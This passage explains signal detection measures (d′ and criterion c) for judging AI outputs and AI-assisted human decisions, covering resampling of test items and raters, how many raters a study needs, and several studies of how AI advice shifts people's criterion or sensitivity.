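If the 200 outputs from each model are independent, the 95% interval for the change in d′ from model 1 to model 2 is about −0.99 to 0.25 under the any-error rule and −0.68 to 0.83 under the major-error rule. Both intervals include zero, so this test is too small to show whether d′ differs between the models under either rule, even before allowing for differences between raters.

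If both models answered the same questions, the analyst can resample the questions and keep both models' answers to each question drawn. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) does this with 253 test items, using the same random draw for every model and scoring rule so that none gets easier questions by chance. Wu and colleagues similarly resampled whole cases, because results for different versions of the same case were strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85).

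The analyst can also resample the raters to include differences between them. *Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search* (2024) did this 20,000 times with twelve radiologists.

This works poorly with very few raters. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four raters, and preferably more, for conclusions about raters in general. They estimated how many patients a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC between two kinds of scan. The study would need 170 patients with six radiologists and 213 with five. With three, even 2,000 would not be enough. A study with two or three raters can still draw conclusions about those raters, as long as it says that its conclusions are limited to them.

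### Two kinds of AI assistance

Comparing conditions on both d′ and c can reveal a change that doesn't show up in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no help. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore evidence and uncertainty but received no recommendation.

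The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy or d′. But compared with no help, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and the exploration tools. Without a recommendation, the exploration tools lowered it by only 0.09, which was not significant. All the groups saw the same puzzles, so a different mix of cases cannot explain the shift.

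The signal in this experiment is a theme rather than a flawed output, so a lower c means that people were more willing to say a theme was present. It does not mean they were more willing to reject the AI's advice.

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it may not have made the decisions worse. The estimated baseline for c was 1.16, a strong lean towards saying no theme was present, and a reduction of 0.34 would still leave it at 0.82. Suppose d′ was 1 and half the puzzles contained the theme. The shift would then raise the hit rate from 25% to 37%, the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%, and accuracy from 60% to 64%. Whether the lower criterion is better depends on how common themes are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. In a criminal investigation, where a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person, the extra false alarms might matter more than the extra hits.

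The contrast between the two kinds of assistance is also less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for the group without recommendations runs from about −0.21 to 0.03, which includes the −0.19 found for recommendations alone. One result is significant and the other is not, but that does not show that they differ. The evidence is stronger for recommendations with explanations, where the shift was largest. With only ten training and ten test puzzles per person, the individual estimates of d′ and c are rough.

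Other interventions mainly change sensitivity. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested a course on recognising AI-generated images. After the course, d′ rose by 0.36, while c fell by a non-significant 0.12, even though the course showed 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which could have just taught the analysts to answer "AI" more often.

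The two measures can also show which remedy is worth trying. Berger and colleagues compared people who received AI advice with a method that combines independent human and AI judgements. In a task about detecting deception, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, so the advised group could have matched the combined method just by accepting more advice. In another task, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, the advised group could have matched it only by becoming much better at telling good advice from bad.
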